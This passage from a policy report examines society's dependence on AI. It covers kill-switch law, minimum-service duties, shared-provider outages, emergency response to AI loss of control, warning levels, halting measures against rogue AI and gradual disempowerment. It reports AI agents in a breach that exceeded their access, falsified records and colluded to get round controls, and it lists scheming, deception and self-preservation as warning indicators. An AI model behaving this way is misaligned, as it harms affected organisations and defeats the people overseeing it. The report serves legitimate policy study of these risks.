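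The objection most relevant to dependence came from Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warned in ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt workflows "overnight" and do economic harm if the government used it too readily. The Kill Switch Act deals with this only in part. When writing the general rules, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. But when the Secretary issues an emergency order, the response has to be proportionate only to the incident. That clause does not require anyone to consider how stopping the system would affect a hospital that relies on it.

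### A duty to keep a minimum service

Perez proposes a legal duty that would make orders to stop an AI system less damaging. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a defined minimum service while the system is stopped, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water. Each sector would have its own rules for this minimum, because an hour without triage does a very different amount of harm from an hour without payments. The authority that orders the stop would need a similar plan so that it could keep working without the systems it might have to shut down.

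He argues that no existing continuity law requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI, citing American rules for health data, electricity and banking. The British rules come closer than he acknowledges, since a bank must stay within its tolerance whichever system fails. But a bank could meet those rules by switching to a second AI model, which would not help if a government order or a shared fault disabled both. The proposed duty would also cover hospitals and water companies, which the financial rules don't.

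Perez does not estimate what the duty would cost. The contact centre described earlier could comply and still keep most of its savings from automation. But where the minimum is almost the whole service, an organisation might in effect have to keep its old system. Legislators would have to decide whether that is worth the money, and whether customers or taxpayers should pay.

He would also delay when some of an agent's actions become final, for example by holding a bank transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The delay would apply only where the possible harm justifies it. The payment agent described earlier took 40 minutes to issue its 400 instructions. If the law had required the bank to hold each payment for an hour, none of them would have settled when the clerk noticed the mistake, and the company could have recalled them all. But suppliers would also wait up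 to an hour longer for every correct payment.

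## Emergencies that no single organisation can handle

Perez's minimum-service duty would apply to each organisation separately. A hospital, a bank and a water company could each comply with it and still fail together if their AI systems run on the same model.

### Three services and one reserve team

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a water company all use AI assistants from one provider to answer urgent calls. An organisation whose assistant fails can call on a regional reserve of 60 trained people. To maintain a minimum service, the hospital needs 40 of them, the bank 30 and the water company 20. Each organisation's plan worked when it was rehearsed alone, but a failure at the provider could leave all three needing the reserve at once, and together they need 90 people.

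When the provider goes down, the three organisations need 90 people at once.

| How they divide the 60 | Hospital (needs 40) | Bank (needs 30) | Water company (needs 20) | Services that reach their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to need | 27 | 20 | 13 | None |
| First come, first served, with the hospital last | 10 | 30 | 20 | Two |
| Hospital and water company first | 40 | 0 | 20 | Two |

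Dividing the people evenly among the hospital, the water company and the bank leaves all three below their minimum. Serving whoever asks first favours whichever notices the outage soonest, which could easily be the bank. Putting the hospital and the water company first probably saves the most lives, but the bank also has a contract for those people and no reason to give them up. Before an outage happens, someone outside the three organisations needs to have the authority to decide.

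The reserve looked big enough because the organisations expected their assistants to fail at different times. If each assistant is down on 2% of days and the failures are unrelated, the hospital and the bank will need the reserve on the same day about once in seven years. But if outages at the shared provider cause half of each assistant's downtime, all three organisations will need it together on three or four days a year.

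The responders may also depend on the AI that failed. If the reserve team's rota software runs on it, someone would have to phone 60 people and may not have a list of their numbers. Officials who normally use a model to summarise incoming reports would have to read them all. Rival AI providers may have no spare capacity.

A shared model can also malfunction while it is still running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that institutions that share models or decision processes may fail together. If an update made all three assistants miss urgent calls, there would be no outage to alert anyone, and each organisation might assume that the complaints it received came from a local problem.

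### Who would notice, and who would act

Some governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Listing AI incidents in a plan does not by itself establish when an emergency has begun or who should respond.

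*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, covers the most serious cases. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The report identifies gaps at every stage of responding to such incidents.

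| Stage | Gap | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No agreement on the best warning signs; developers do most of the testing, with little independent checking | A shared definition and criteria, more reliable tests, and wider information-sharing, including on where computing power is |
| Escalation | No clear threshold for starting an emergency response | Agreed procedures, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps compulsory reporting |
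| Containment | Ordinary cybersecurity may not be enough, especially if the system has gained resources before anyone notices | Fast and flexible containment measures, more research on them, and better protection of model weights |

A year later, the Hugging Face breach exposed the first two gaps. The company noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI had not acted on earlier warnings. California now requires large developers to report critical incidents, which partly meets one recommendation.

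These recommendations mostly concern the AI system rather than the services that rely on it. If a provider contained a faulty model by shutting it down, the hospital, the bank and the water company would need their 90 people within the hour. The provider therefore has to know who the model's most critical customers are and include warning them in its containment plan.

Officials also had trouble with escalation when they practised it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They also had to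 rely on the developer's account of the risk. Their government had publicly backed the developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a company the country had invested in. Later in the exercise, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

The officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance, independent experts who could assess a model, and international arrangements that could start quickly. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings. At most 60 people took part, and the scenario involved criminal misuse, so the exercises are better evidence of what governments lack than of how they would handle a failed AI service.

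Responders may also not know whose system is causing the harm. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was working out who was responsible. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, recommends diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts who can contact each other directly. Such contacts might have helped Hugging Face trace its attackers to OpenAI sooner.

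### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wants to give policymakers earlier warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that would signal danger in theory, from indications, which are documented cases of them. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. The indications then determine a warning level:

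| Level | What researchers or users have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls that no longer work, and large-scale harm with few ways to contain it |

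The Hugging Face breach is hard to place on this scale because the scale combines how serious the behaviour is with where it happens. The agents gained access they had no right to, falsified some of their records and worked together to get round controls, which arguably counts as three indicators in one case. They also harmed a real company. This suggests Level 4, but the agents were taking part in a test of an unreleased model, which suggests Level 1. Officials who had agreed to act at Level 4 could have spent the first day arguing about which level applied.

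Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have appeared in some form. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges that there was not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, so the levels track possible precursors rather than a measured probability. None of the indicators measures dependence. A perfectly obedient model would stay at Level 0 even if every hospital in a country relied on it and none had a fallback. To see that danger, governments would need to count separately how many essential services rely on each provider.

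### Halting AI on a large scale

A government facing many dangerous systems might want to halt a whole kind of AI activity, which takes more preparation than ordering one company to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could help, about half of which concern the chips and data centres that AI needs. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

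In the paper's preliminary grading, 15 measures face no technical obstacle, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Another 12 need significant work. The remaining eight, including chips that can prove their location, have no working prototypes. Most of the plans the paper considers for a halt rely on some of these eight, so governments would have to start developing those measures well before they needed them.

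One plan, called Last-minute Wake-up, assumes that leaders act only after substantial harm. They would first deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of computing power. In the emergency, authorities would need to find the machines running the dangerous system, keep it from spreading and shut it down. Barnett and colleagues consider the shutdown fairly straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they doubt that anyone could find every copy, and a shutdown may not be technically possible.

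The grades measure technical readiness to halt AI, not the harm a halt would do. Inspecting a data centre disrupts very little, but switching it off stops every service that runs there. A government could have the technical means to halt AI long before its hospitals could operate without it.

The same paper briefly proposes circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, where AI systems could set off one failure after another. Stock exchanges already pause trading when prices fall too far. A circuit breaker leaves the AI running but stops its mistakes from spreading. For example, a medicine wholesaler could hold any AI agent's order for more than twice a hospital's usual amount. This would protect other hospitals' supplies from a faulty purchasing model. But it would also delay an order from a hospital that needed the medicine after a train crash, so somebody has to be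 on duty to release genuine orders.

### The damage from last-resort measures

RAND has also examined what could be done about an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of the US government. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice. He leaves out more local steps, such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he expects those to matter too.

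| Measure | Collateral damage | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics on the ground | Loss of the power, communications and computing that people would need to fight back; other nuclear powers might mistake it for an attack and retaliate | Nobody can predict how much equipment would survive |
| Shutting down the global internet | Massive economic harm, and disruption to finance, public safety, traffic control, armed forces and industrial controls | It would be incomplete, and would contain the AI system without removing it |
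| Releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system | The tools might themselves get out of control or have unintended effects | They are speculative, and might not work against a sophisticated system |

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, that countries should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He argues that the nuclear option must hurt the AI system more than it hurts people's ability to respond, which is a sensible test for the other options too. An internet shutdown would do badly on this test because many fallbacks also need the internet. The reserve team could not log in from home, and a second AI provider would also be unreachable.

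### Losing control without an emergency

Dependence might also take control away from people so slowly that no threshold is ever crossed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
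3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company can use its wealth to influence laws, and then use the laws to get richer.
6. If many systems drift away from what people want at once, people could permanently lose their influence over them, and eventually even the means to survive.

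The argument relies most on the claim that being needed gives people influence. A state that depends on its workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies instead would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. This is plausible but hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, nobody has ever seen a society that did not need human labour.

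They expect competition to drive the change, because companies that keep strict human oversight will lose business to those that don't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it more necessary to use AI for those jobs. The contact centre that kept cutting staff as its assistant improved was going through the same change on a small scale.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the path to permanent human disempowerment into four steps and calls for separate evidence for each. People hand important decisions to AI, their ability to shape events declines, they lose any realistic way to take the decisions back, and the loss becomes permanent. Evidence that people delegate a lot establishes only the first step. They may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone arguing that disempowerment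 would be permanent has to explain how all three would fail.

### Reasons to doubt it

Competition among suppliers gives users some protection against dependence on a single model. The Pentagon could drop Claude because ChatGPT and Grok were available. But changing suppliers doesn't return any work to people. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about dependence on AI as a whole, and competition may increase that dependence because each supplier tries to take over more of the customer's work.

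A stronger answer is for a society to keep enough people who can run its essential services. It can then take back the work and can tell when an AI system is doing it badly. But a company that pays to keep these people has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. A rule covering every company in a sector would remove that disadvantage at home, though not against competitors abroad.

An organisation can also make delegation reversible. It can hand over a task for a year, keep the right to take it back, and have people do the task for a week to check that they still can. If they do it worse each year, the organisation has a measurable warning that it is losing the ability to use that right. None of the withdrawals described earlier tested this ability for long, because most users soon had an AI model again.

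Depending on a system doesn't by itself remove people's control over it. Few cities could go without electricity for a month, yet people still decide who owns the grid, what it charges and where the lines run. Hospitals keep generators, and engineers know how to restart a failed network. But AI, unlike a power grid, can advise the regulator and do the engineers' thinking for them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier technologies took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex ones, whereas AI may replace human judgement across almost all tasks. The record with electricity is therefore reassuring only while people continue to make the decisions about AI.

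In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the argument leaves out society's reaction. He says it includes feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the deterioration. He expects people who are losing influence to organise and fight back, and he cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology makes new actions possible but people decide whether to take them.

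This criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to win over governments and public opinion. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and he warns that the conflict could itself be severe. Fear of advanced AI might disrupt society before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. The kill-switch bills introduced after the Hugging Face breach support his view that societies react. But those bills followed a sudden, visible incident, which a gradual loss of influence may never produce.

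### What each measure protects, and who pays

| Measure | What it protects | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve capacity | The minimum service during an outage, and some human skill | The organisations that share it, or taxpayers | People are paid to be ready for something rare |
| Joint exercises | The first hours of the response | Everyone who takes part, in staff time | They add no capacity |
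| Provider diversity | Some services when one provider fails | Organisations that give up their preferred provider | Providers may share a cloud, a flaw or a government |
| Limits on AI in certain functions | Human skill and authority in those functions | Customers and taxpayers | Everyone gives up the benefits of AI there, every day |

Enlarging the reserve from 60 people to 90 would cost the three organisations £1.5 million a year, at £50,000 per person. They could avoid this if the bank moved to an unrelated provider. The hospital and the water company would then need exactly 60 people when their shared provider failed. Moving the water company instead would not be enough, because the hospital and the bank need 70 between them.

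The bank has little reason to move, though, because it would pay for new tests and software while the hospital would get most of the benefit. Left to themselves, all three will probably stay with whichever provider suits them best. The hospital could contribute to the bank's costs, or a regulator could require some essential services to use different providers.

The hospital could also keep people answering its urgent calls and use AI only for routine ones. At the same salary, 40 staff would cost £2 million a year, and the other two services would need only 50 people from the reserve. Patients might be worse off on ordinary days if the AI answers faster or makes fewer mistakes. But this would address the worry about gradual loss of control better than a second provider would, because the hospital would still have people who do the work and can judge how well a machine does it.

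Joint exercises are the cheapest first step. One drill would show the three organisations that they are all planning to rely on the same 60 people, and they could then discuss who should pay for the other 30.
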